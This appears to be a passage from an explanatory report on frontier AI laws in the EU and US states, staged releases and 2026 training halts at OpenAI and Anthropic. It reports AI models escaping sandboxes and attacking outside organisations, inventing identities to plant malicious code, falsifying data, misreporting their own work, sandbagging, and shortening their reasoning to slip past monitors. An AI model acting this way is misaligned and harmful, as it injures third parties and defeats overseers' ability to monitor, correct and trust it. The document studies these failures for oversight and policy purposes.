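California passed the first of the American laws, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in December 2025 and a heavily amended version in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois enacted the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) in July 2026. The three laws share whole paragraphs, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as a national standard in practice, because developers will offer the same models in these states as elsewhere.

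The American laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European limit. They cover Heron but not Egret. However, the count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so Egret would be covered if its developer used a little over 2 × 10²⁵ operations on further post-training. Including this compute partly addresses the criticism that compute limits ignore post-training, but it doesn't address gains from letting a model compute for longer when people use it.

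Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", which had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including affiliated companies. The laws cover catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition only includes harm that results from the model giving expert-level help with weapons, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. It excludes bias and everyday misinformation, which Gasser wanted people to take more seriously. The laws don't quantify "material", so they set no maximum probability for such an incident.

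A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it sets capability thresholds, reduces risks, uses outside assessors, secures its weights and manages internal use. None of the laws specifies the thresholds, but they require the developer to follow its own framework, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty if it doesn't. If Heron's developer wrote that it would stop training at a certain threshold and then kept going, it would break the law.

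The company can also delete that promise, but it must then publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. These laws would prevent a company from quietly ignoring a pledge to pause that it still publishes, but they would not have prevented Anthropic from withdrawing its pledge, which it did openly and with reasons.

When a large developer releases a model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. It can release this report at the same time as the model, so regulators may not learn about a worrying test result before customers do.

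The main differences are in the deadlines, audits and penalties:

| | European Union | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Start | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |
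| Deadline for incident reports | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious security breach | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Required outside check | Evaluation of the model under the Code, with exceptions | None | None | Yearly audit of compliance |
| Highest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
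| Power to stop a release on safety grounds | Yes | No | No | No |

All three states also require a developer to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The definition of an incident matters more than the reporting deadline, which is 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. In all three states, the theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. Deception by a model counts without an injury, but only if it undermines the developer's controls outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. If spies copied Heron's weights, the developer would probably have nothing to report as an incident in California or New York until someone was injured, and a quick report would then be of little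 use. In the European Union, the same theft could start the five-day deadline for reporting a serious security breach.

### The Illinois audit

Unlike California and New York, Illinois requires an independent audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes this requirement as the first of its kind.

Under the engrossed bill, which preceded the signed law, a large developer would hire an auditor with expertise in frontier model safety each year. Neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result. The auditor would see unredacted documents, though the developer could restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read them on the premises. The auditor's report would describe any material departures from the law and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer would have to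 publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

This fixes some of the problems that Ziosi and colleagues found in voluntary audits. For example, a developer can't withhold an unfavorable report. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and it redacts the report itself. It must justify the redactions as far as it can without revealing the information they protect.

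The audit is also limited to checking whether the company complied with its duties on frameworks and reports, and doesn't require the auditor to decide whether the model is safe. A developer could publish a lax framework, follow it perfectly and pass, so the audit's usefulness depends on how good the framework is.

### Whether a state can stop a model

New York and Illinois prohibit large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model there unless they file a disclosure statement and pay their share of the supervising office's costs. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement mainly contains names, addresses, owners and contact details, and filing doesn't depend on a model's safety. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of even the smallest company that has to file.

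None of the three laws lets an official halt training or block a release because a model is too dangerous. The attorneys general can sue for penalties and can also use other laws, but a developer that has published an honest report of a model's serious risks has done most of what these three laws require at release.

Earlier proposals in California and New York were stricter than the final laws. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, included a shutdown capability and stricter testing rules. SB 53 has neither, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Its penalties were up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for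 later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final law also lacks the outside audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts.

The loss of the whistleblower protections matters for enforcement, because employees may be the only people who know that a company is ignoring its framework. California and Illinois forbid developers from punishing safety staff who report a substantial danger to the authorities, and require large developers to give those staff an anonymous way to report internally.

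### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

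Boards and auditors can pressure a chief executive to stop a dangerous project. But if the chief executive refuses and the board supports the refusal, the government can't use a voluntary accord to force the company to stop.

### Federal bills and the fight over state laws

Congress has not passed a comparable law. Much of the federal debate has been about pre-emption, which means using federal law to override the laws of the states. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. (This would have been a moratorium on regulating AI, not on developing it.)

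The White House then tried other means. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws, and withheld some broadband money from states whose laws it considered "onerous". In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement that a federal regulatory scheme pre-empts any state law that conflicts with it. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that neither a president nor an agency can abolish state laws this way (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

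Even if Butler is right about the law, pressure can weaken or stop state laws without a court ruling. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it with a weaker one in May 2026, while xAI and the Justice Department were suing. In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a bill much like SB 53, which passed a House committee without dissent. The White House wrote to the leader of the state's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and thought it unfixable. The bill died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

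In June 2026, Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte published a draft federal bill that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). That month, 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing a three-year freeze on state AI laws.

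In July, Trahan and Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would apply to developers training models with more than 10²⁶ operations. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. On 19 November, Trahan instead proposed a federal minimum standard that would override weaker state laws and leave more protective ones in force.

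If federal law set only a floor that states could exceed, courts might have to decide which law is more protective. Suppose the federal law required developers to report any theft of model weights within ten days. New York requires a report within 72 hours, but only if the theft has hurt someone. A court could reasonably find either law more protective, because New York's deadline is shorter but the federal rule would cover more thefts.

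The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't accepted her changes. She would have to reintroduce the bill in the new Congress, which meets in January. The president could veto it, and the Democrats are well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto.

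Other proposals include a federal law drafted by Anthropic and a bill to ban superintelligence. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the US government to be able to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. The European Commission already has roughly the same power over releases.

### Objections to these laws

Regulators get most of their information from the companies they regulate. A developer chooses the tests, runs many of them, and decides what to report. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the Illinois audit as a move from disclosure to independent verification. The audit is an improvement, but an auditor who checks compliance may never try to get past Heron's filters. The EU's approach is better because outside evaluators and the Commission can examine the model itself. That requires enough competent people,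 and the Code's exception for companies that can't find an evaluator suggests that its drafters expected a shortage.

Critics also complain that the duties can turn into paperwork. The American laws may encourage companies to keep that paperwork vague, because they can be penalised for breaking a commitment but not for failing to make one. A lawyer would therefore have good reason to recommend that every developer copy xAI's change of wording from "would" to "may".

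Supporters of the American approach reply that disclosure is a first step. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as a way to build the evidence for later regulation "without freezing a technology" of great economic and scientific importance. Disclosure is a reasonable way to learn about risks that emerge gradually, but a poor way to deal with a model that could do enormous damage in its first month on sale. The law would record the danger accurately without giving any authority the power to act on it.

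Industry representatives worry about the cost of state AI laws. Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) argued at a debate in December 2026 that inconsistent state rules are especially burdensome for smaller businesses and could drive some services out of a state (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035, almost entirely because faster adoption of AI would bring in extra tax revenue. The estimate rests on the association's own assumptions.

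The argument is much weaker for the laws described here than for AI regulation in general. A start-up that builds a chatbot on somebody else's model has no duties under them, and a small company that trains its own frontier model has only basic ones, such as publishing a short report and disclosing incidents. Among the large developers, an audit would still be a bigger burden for a company with $600 million in revenue than for one with $60 billion. The exemption for smaller companies also has a drawback, because a model can be dangerous whatever its developer earns. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that more legislation may then be necessary.

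Rules that depend on release can also miss internal use. The AI Act's obligations mostly concern models that a company places on the market, and the model report is due just before release. A signatory of the Code must consider development and internal use when it decides whether a risk is acceptable, but the AI Office may not see that reasoning until the company is about to release the model.

The American laws deal with internal use more directly. A large developer must explain in its framework how it manages the risks of this use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. It must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Three months is a long time for a company that uses AI to speed up its own research. If the company found in June that Heron could do most of its researchers' work,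 California might not hear about it until September, after Heron had helped design its successor.

Trahan's rewritten bill would require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement, according to Lau and colleagues. She has published only an outline so far. To catch Heron in time, an audit would have to take place during the work, and the auditor would need to be able to contact someone with the power to order the company to stop.

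## Staged release, from GPT-2 to GPT-6 Astra

None of the three American state laws lets an official block a release, and the European Commission can intervene only after it has found grounds to do so. The developer therefore mostly decides how fast to release a finished model. It can sell the model to everyone at once or release it in stages, starting with a few users.

### What a staged release needs

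Suppose Heron's developer first gives it to 300 vetted companies. They may discover that Heron deletes files it shouldn't, but they won't reveal what extortionists would do with it, because the vetting is meant to keep extortionists out.

The developer also withholds some abilities, such as writing code that exploits a security flaw, and monitors what users request and what Heron does. Before the first stage starts, it should write down what would justify the next one, for example 60 days in which nobody gets past the filters. Otherwise, deadlines or pressure from the sales department are likely to determine when the next stage begins. The developer also has to keep the weights on its own servers so that it can withdraw access, although closing a customer's account doesn't delete an exploit that Heron has already written.

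Limited use may not reveal rare failures. If the 300 companies run 3,000 tasks without a serious failure, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate of such failures is below about one in 1,000. But if the public then runs ten million tasks a day, a rate just below that limit would mean almost 10,000 serious failures a day.

### GPT-2 in four sizes

OpenAI made staged release well known in February 2019, when it announced the language model GPT-2 but published only the smallest version, which had 124 million parameters (weights). It feared that people would use the full model, which had 1.5 billion, to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. OpenAI published a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November.

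Between these steps, OpenAI shared larger versions with research partners, who studied possible misuse and ways to detect machine-written text. By November it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and its own detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text. Some researchers objected to the delay because outsiders couldn't check OpenAI's claims about a model they didn't have.

This release restricted the size of the model, but anyone could download each version. OpenAI couldn't take a version back, so it could only withhold the next size up. It didn't completely control that either, because in August two recent Brown University graduates published their own copy of the full model, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. A developer that stages a release therefore gains time only until somebody else publishes something similar.

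The absence of misuse doesn't show that the caution worked, since GPT-2 wrote fairly poor propaganda and might have done little harm anyway. But the nine-month staged release was a small burden for OpenAI and produced some useful research.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In 2026 Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, to selected partners under a programme called Project Glasswing. The partners were meant to use the model to find and fix security flaws before attackers had a comparable tool, whereas GPT-2's partners had mainly studied the model they were given.

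Such a head start is valuable if the partners can repair software faster than rivals can build similar models. It also gives the chosen companies an advantage over everyone not on the list, such as a small hospital with old software. It isn't obvious who should decide when the list grows. Claw Times, a news aggregator, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the White House opposed wider access, partly because more demand might strain the government's own use of the model. If this third-hand report is right, the government had an interest as a customer as well as in security.

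The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, examined early versions of Mythos Preview before release. It simulated the model working as a research assistant inside an AI company to check whether the model would sabotage safety research. Restricting outside customers' access doesn't reduce this risk, because it comes from internal use.

### Who got GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Vetted organisations in its Daybreak programme got access first, and paying ChatGPT customers and software developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A delay of a few days gives OpenAI time to notice a broken filter, but hardly enough to observe a criminal campaign. The delay still annoyed customers. Sam Altman apologised and promised broader access soon,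 according to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*.

The restrictions on hacking were stricter. At launch, users could have Astra review code for security flaws, but OpenAI blocked it from creating exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a plan to open advanced security work to a small group of testers, then expand access for defensive use through a scheme called Daybreak Blue.

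OpenAI had good reason to withhold these abilities. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that experts at the company gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and told it to break in, without any hints. Astra succeeded after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to break into the official version. It also took control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

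Irregular, an outside security company, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI relied on the more alarming evidence and classified Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, its first model to reach that level.

### Why OpenAI released it

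Under its 2025 safety policy, OpenAI had to halt development of a "Critical" model until the safeguards matched the danger. It delayed parts of Astra's development and release, including some training, and then decided the safeguards were sufficient. For that decision, its leadership relied partly on an internal report with details that OpenAI won't publish because they could help attackers.

OpenAI gave two main reasons for its confidence. The first was better protection against misuse. In a test with prompts designed to get around the models' training, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Filters and account checks add further protection.

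The second was that Astra seemed less likely to go beyond its instructions. In July OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a hacking test, so the company built a similar test with a tempting target outside the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that target in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, while Astra never did. OpenAI also monitors Astra's reasoning and actions in outside use and can stop a task automatically.

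These are reasonable grounds for preferring Astra to GPT-5.6 Sol, but they don't establish how often Astra will cause serious harm or whether that rate is acceptable. OpenAI cautions that zero attacks in one test doesn't show that Astra would respect every limit in real settings.

### What the outside testers could judge

OpenAI includes findings from several outside testers in the system card. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days to evaluate Astra. In one of its simulated research tasks, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100.

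Although the results look like a large improvement, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment". The testing period was short, and Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of Apollo's samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum.

Apollo was judging how much its own results could show, not all the evidence about Astra. Rodriguez (2026) slightly overstated this in a podcast episode, describing it as testers telling OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe. Still, OpenAI couldn't count Apollo's results as reassurance.

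AISI tested Astra in a simulated hacking exercise where the internet appeared to be open by accident and earlier attempts had failed. In some runs, Astra tried to slip malicious code into software projects outside the exercise. It first invented identities and made useful contributions to win the developers' trust. Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

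Astra's reasoning often mentioned that the environment might be simulated, which it was. AISI couldn't tell how much this affected Astra's behaviour. If Astra attacks only systems it correctly identifies as fake, the result is much less worrying. However, in earlier security incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of real systems as simulated before going beyond what they were allowed to do.

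AISI also found that, without writing down its reasoning, Astra could solve maths problems that take a person about 31 minutes, compared with under 4 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. This matters because OpenAI relies partly on reading models' written reasoning to catch misbehaviour. AISI didn't have time to test whether Astra could evade monitors during long tasks, and made no claim about how well anyone could monitor it overall.

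OpenAI's tests confirmed part of the problem. Researchers instructed Astra to attack a planted target and told it that a monitor was reading only its reasoning. Astra then wrote less, and that monitor missed some attacks. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions caught all of them.

Transformer, a publication on AI, called the release irresponsible because OpenAI knew that its most important evidence of the model's good behaviour was questionable. It quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as promising to "withhold scaling" if the company's ability to monitor its models falls below a certain level. This is a promise of a conditional pause, but he didn't specify the level, so nobody outside the company can check whether Astra came close to it.

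### When a model recognises the test

AISI was studying this problem before Astra. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examined whether four earlier models could tell a test from real use and whether they would sabotage safety research.

An invented calculation shows how test awareness weakens the evidence. Suppose a model would misbehave in 10% of real situations but never does so when it recognises a test. The developer runs 100 tests:

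| Share of tests the model recognises | Tests that still tell the developer something | Chance that the developer sees no misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | Less than 0.01% |
| 50% | 50 | 0.5% |
| 90% | 10 | 35% |
| 99% | 1 | 90% |

A model that recognised half of its tests would still almost certainly reveal any tendency to misbehave in the others. But Astra may have recognised more than 50.6% of its tests, because that figure counts only the cases where it wrote that it might be in a test. The tests it recognises may also be the ones most likely to elicit misbehaviour, because an easy opportunity looks suspicious.

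Recognising a test can also help a model hide an ability. When researchers told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried this secretly. In a staged release, a model that hid a dangerous ability could reach the public before its developer had built the necessary safeguards.

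Astra was following instructions in that experiment. Transformer quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as "very worried" that the model also underperforms on safety work without being told to. Williams is close to the evidence, but his concern is not a measurement.

Test awareness is less of a problem in realistic settings. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks from its employees' past work with coding agents and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol redo the final step in simulation. It flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in only 9.6% of these tasks, and the improvement remained when OpenAI excluded cases where either model had shown such awareness. This is better evidence than the planted target. But OpenAI identified misbehaviour by reading the models' reasoning, and Astra tends to write less of it, so some of the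 apparent improvement may be due to misbehaviour that OpenAI couldn't see.

The first stage of a release has an important advantage over any simulation because customers use the model for real work. If the model behaves worse outside tests, the developer can find out while the model has a few hundred customers instead of millions. This works only if the developer can recognise the misbehaviour. A model that detects it is being observed may also behave well until the observation ends, so the developer should monitor it just as closely at later stages.

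### Weights that nobody can recall

Astra's developer can switch it off. A developer that publishes a model's weights loses this option because every copy works without the developer's servers. Users can also remove the model's safeguards by training it further.

In 2026 the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI proposed rules for open-weight models. Z.AI, formerly Zhipu AI, was one of the companies that promised a safety policy in 2024 but had not published one a year later. Their framework, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), recommends that developers set lower capability thresholds for open-weight models than for models on a company's own servers, because an ability that is tolerable behind filters and account checks may be too dangerous without them.

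They would therefore judge a model by what a skilled, well-funded attacker could make of it. If Heron refuses dangerous biology questions but answers them after further training, its developer has to treat it as a model that answers them. Testers would need full access to the weights so they could try to remove the safeguards before release. One such attacker could put a dangerous model in many hands, since anyone can download the altered copy.

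To set the threshold, the developer considers where people might use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society could withstand the harm. Tse and colleagues then sort models into three zones:

- In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even from altered copies, and the developer can publish the weights.
- In the yellow zone, the developer restricts or stages access, for example by keeping the model on its own servers while testing continues.
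- In the red zone, the developer suspends the release and reassesses the model.

Z.AI's GLM-5.3 went through something like the yellow zone in August 2026. Vetted security partners tested it first, other users then got access through Z.AI's servers, and Z.AI published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This sequence is better than GPT-2's because Z.AI could still decide not to publish the weights after users had tried the full model.

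Removing dangerous material from the training data is one of the most durable safeguards, since further training can't simply reactivate what a model never learnt. But a user can still supply the missing knowledge through a search tool. Methods that try to make a trained model forget such material are weaker, and researchers have undone some of them by training the model on as few as ten unrelated examples.

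The framework improves on policies that treat open and closed models alike, but it has no numerical risk tolerance. Tse and colleagues prefer a "holistic judgment" of the four factors, which leaves a developer much room to reach the answer it wants. They also let the threshold depend on how resilient the receiving society is. Published weights are available to every society at once, so a developer would have to consider the least prepared, but Tse and colleagues don't explain how.

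They leave loss of control out of their list of risks that open release makes worse, because they see no substantial evidence that it does. I expect the evidence to be thin while models can't yet survive on their own, but no developer could shut down every copy of an openly released model if that later became necessary.

### Staged release compared with a pause on training

A staged release limits people's exposure to a finished model, whereas a pause on training delays the model's completion. Limiting Heron to 300 customers offers no protection if spies steal its weights, but a pause that stopped its training in March would have left only an unfinished model to steal. A staged release also offers no protection if a model escapes control during training or helps design its successor inside the company.

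A company can also stage internal use. OpenAI began requiring Astra models to pass tests before staff could use them, then restricted their use for a period before making them widely available as coding agents. These steps reduce the danger inside the company, but they begin after much of the training is done. OpenAI had also already built GPT-6.1 Astra when it later shelved the model's public release.

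A pause on training produces no evidence about how the unfinished model would behave. If Astra's training had been halted, nobody would have learnt that its reasoning was harder to monitor, and defenders couldn't have used it to find security flaws. If the pause ends on a fixed date and the developer then releases the model to everyone, the public may be worse protected than under a careful staged release.

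A regulator could require both, for instance by forbidding a company to start training a larger model until the current one has spent six months with a limited group of users and outside testers have been able to judge its behaviour. Apollo found that its tests of Astra were largely inconclusive. This didn't prevent Astra's release under OpenAI's own procedure, but it would have delayed the training of Astra's successor under such a rule.

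## The training halts at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

No such rule existed in 2026, but OpenAI and Anthropic halted parts of their work several times that year, mostly after their models got out of a test or training environment. Each company decided what to stop and when to start again. The table lists the halts that affected training.

| Halt | What preceded it | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
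| OpenAI, August | The break-in at Hugging Face, and signs that Astra was "Critical" for hacking | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | The same | The largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, summer | Claude's break-ins at three organisations | External hacking tests and riskier training environments | Several weeks |
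| OpenAI, September | A model in training reached an outside chatbot | Training, evaluation and tool use by the most capable models | 11 days |
| Anthropic, November | No particular incident | Pretraining of the latest model | At least six weeks |

OpenAI also withdrew a model from its own staff in July and shelved the public release of another in September.

### OpenAI's halts in July and August

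The model that OpenAI withdrew from its staff was designed for long tasks. OpenAI explained on 20 July, in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), that such a model can solve hard, open-ended problems, but that its persistence gives it more chances to do something unwanted. During limited internal use, the model failed in new ways that the company's tests had missed, so OpenAI suspended access. It then used the failures to write new tests and improve alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend) on long tasks.

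A day later OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents, which ran on models not yet released to the public, had left their test environment during a hacking test to attack the company. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* quotes OpenAI calling it an "unprecedented cyber incident". Several leading safety experts then signed a public letter asking countries to coordinate the pace of development, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

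Right after the break-in, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored restricted code execution, then decided job by job what could resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, describes this and the larger halts that followed. For two weeks the company stopped reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results, on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold while it used smaller runs to test the safeguards and gather more evidence of good behaviour. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* that it restarted the large run on 28 August. Fortune reported that other research and product work continued throughout.

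OpenAI attributed the August halts to the Hugging Face incident and to preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for hacking. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) already required safeguards during development for models at that level. Sam Altman presented the pause as OpenAI keeping its commitment to step in when capabilities outpace safety, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*.

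OpenAI applied its strictest security rules to Astra once it decided on 7 August that the model might be "Critical", and many Astra jobs stayed paused until engineers had moved them to safer systems. But the agents had already attacked Hugging Face in July, so the threshold did not prevent the break-in. OpenAI itself concluded that it needed to go beyond its existing framework.

OpenAI used the time mainly for security and monitoring. It isolated untrusted code more strictly and removed shared services that an agent might exploit. Before July it had not monitored every training run in which models used tools. Now detectors inspect a model's internal activity at each token (a word or part of a word) it produces, and pass suspicious cases to slower automated investigators. If an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity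 unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

This monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. OpenAI has to keep running it now that the two-week pause has ended, so some of the slowdown is permanent.

### Eleven days in September

On 20 September an internal model in training was trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog. It found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates web addresses, and used the gap to query an outside chatbot, although its task didn't permit this. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that the query didn't identify the person.

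OpenAI's response was more worrying than the query. Its new monitoring flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. Yet the run continued for about two and a half hours because an automatic stop that staff expected did not happen. If the alert belonged in the category with the 30-minute limit, the run should have ended about two hours earlier.

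OpenAI then stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, a much wider halt than in August. It added two independent blocks, either of which would have prevented the query. It also had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems, and the researchers gave these agents code and hints to guide the search.

The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in the configuration of OpenAI's own services. According to a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, these let them escape their sandboxes (isolated environments for running code), move between systems and reach the live internet. They also found ways to communicate when OpenAI meant to keep them apart. The work in August had evidently left several escape routes open. OpenAI said it found no route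 that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, but this does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit.

The exercise also uncovered a flaw in Brotli, a data-compression tool that much popular web software uses, that could let attackers run their own code. A programmer had fixed the cause in February without knowing that it was dangerous, but the Brotli project released the corrected version only after OpenAI reported the flaw, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

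OpenAI fixed the faults, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training on 1 October. Models now train on stored copies of web pages and have no live internet access. The systems still have some connections they need to operate, and OpenAI concedes that future models may find other gaps.

Amodei has asked what anyone would have done with the extra time from a pause in 2023. In September 2026 OpenAI had plenty to do, but its tests needed capable models to attack the defences. A rule that switched off all such models would have prevented the most useful work of the eleven days. A legal pause would need an exception for safety tests, and someone would have to check that companies used the exception only for that purpose.

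### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, with training still paused, OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which wasn't among the models whose training had stopped. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* recounts that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal the model had done worse than GPT-6 Astra in two areas. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead without asking permission, and at times turned to outside tools even where this might be unsafe.

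OpenAI stopped this model because of tests before release, which is how risk management should work. But the model was also a poor product. Altman told CNBC that the decision was in the normal course of business, since the model wouldn't have been good for users. Few customers want an agent that misreports its own work, so the case is weak evidence of whether OpenAI would withhold a model that was very useful to its buyers but dangerous to other people.

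OpenAI rejected GPT-6.1 because it was worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. A model that equalled GPT-6 Astra might have passed, although outside testers had been unable to draw firm conclusions about GPT-6 Astra's alignment. OpenAI hopes to train new versions from the same base model, so it gave up one version and kept most of the underlying work.

Anthropic had just released Claude Opus 5.5 and had a clear lead, so Thezvi suggested that it respond in kind by holding back its next top models until about the end of the year, unless a competitor caught up. He didn't ask for a public promise, because competition law might make one risky.

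### Anthropic's halts

Anthropic disclosed its own incidents on 30 July, when it said that staff reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs had found that Claude had hacked three organisations. In a 31 August post, it said it had halted external tests of hacking ability and had paused, for several weeks, higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings where a model practises. It had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April. It now blocks most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default.

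Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that these changes of pace were a good first step. But he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down", and said serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying the pretraining of its latest model from November to January, by at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. He said no particular incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will extend it if the company isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

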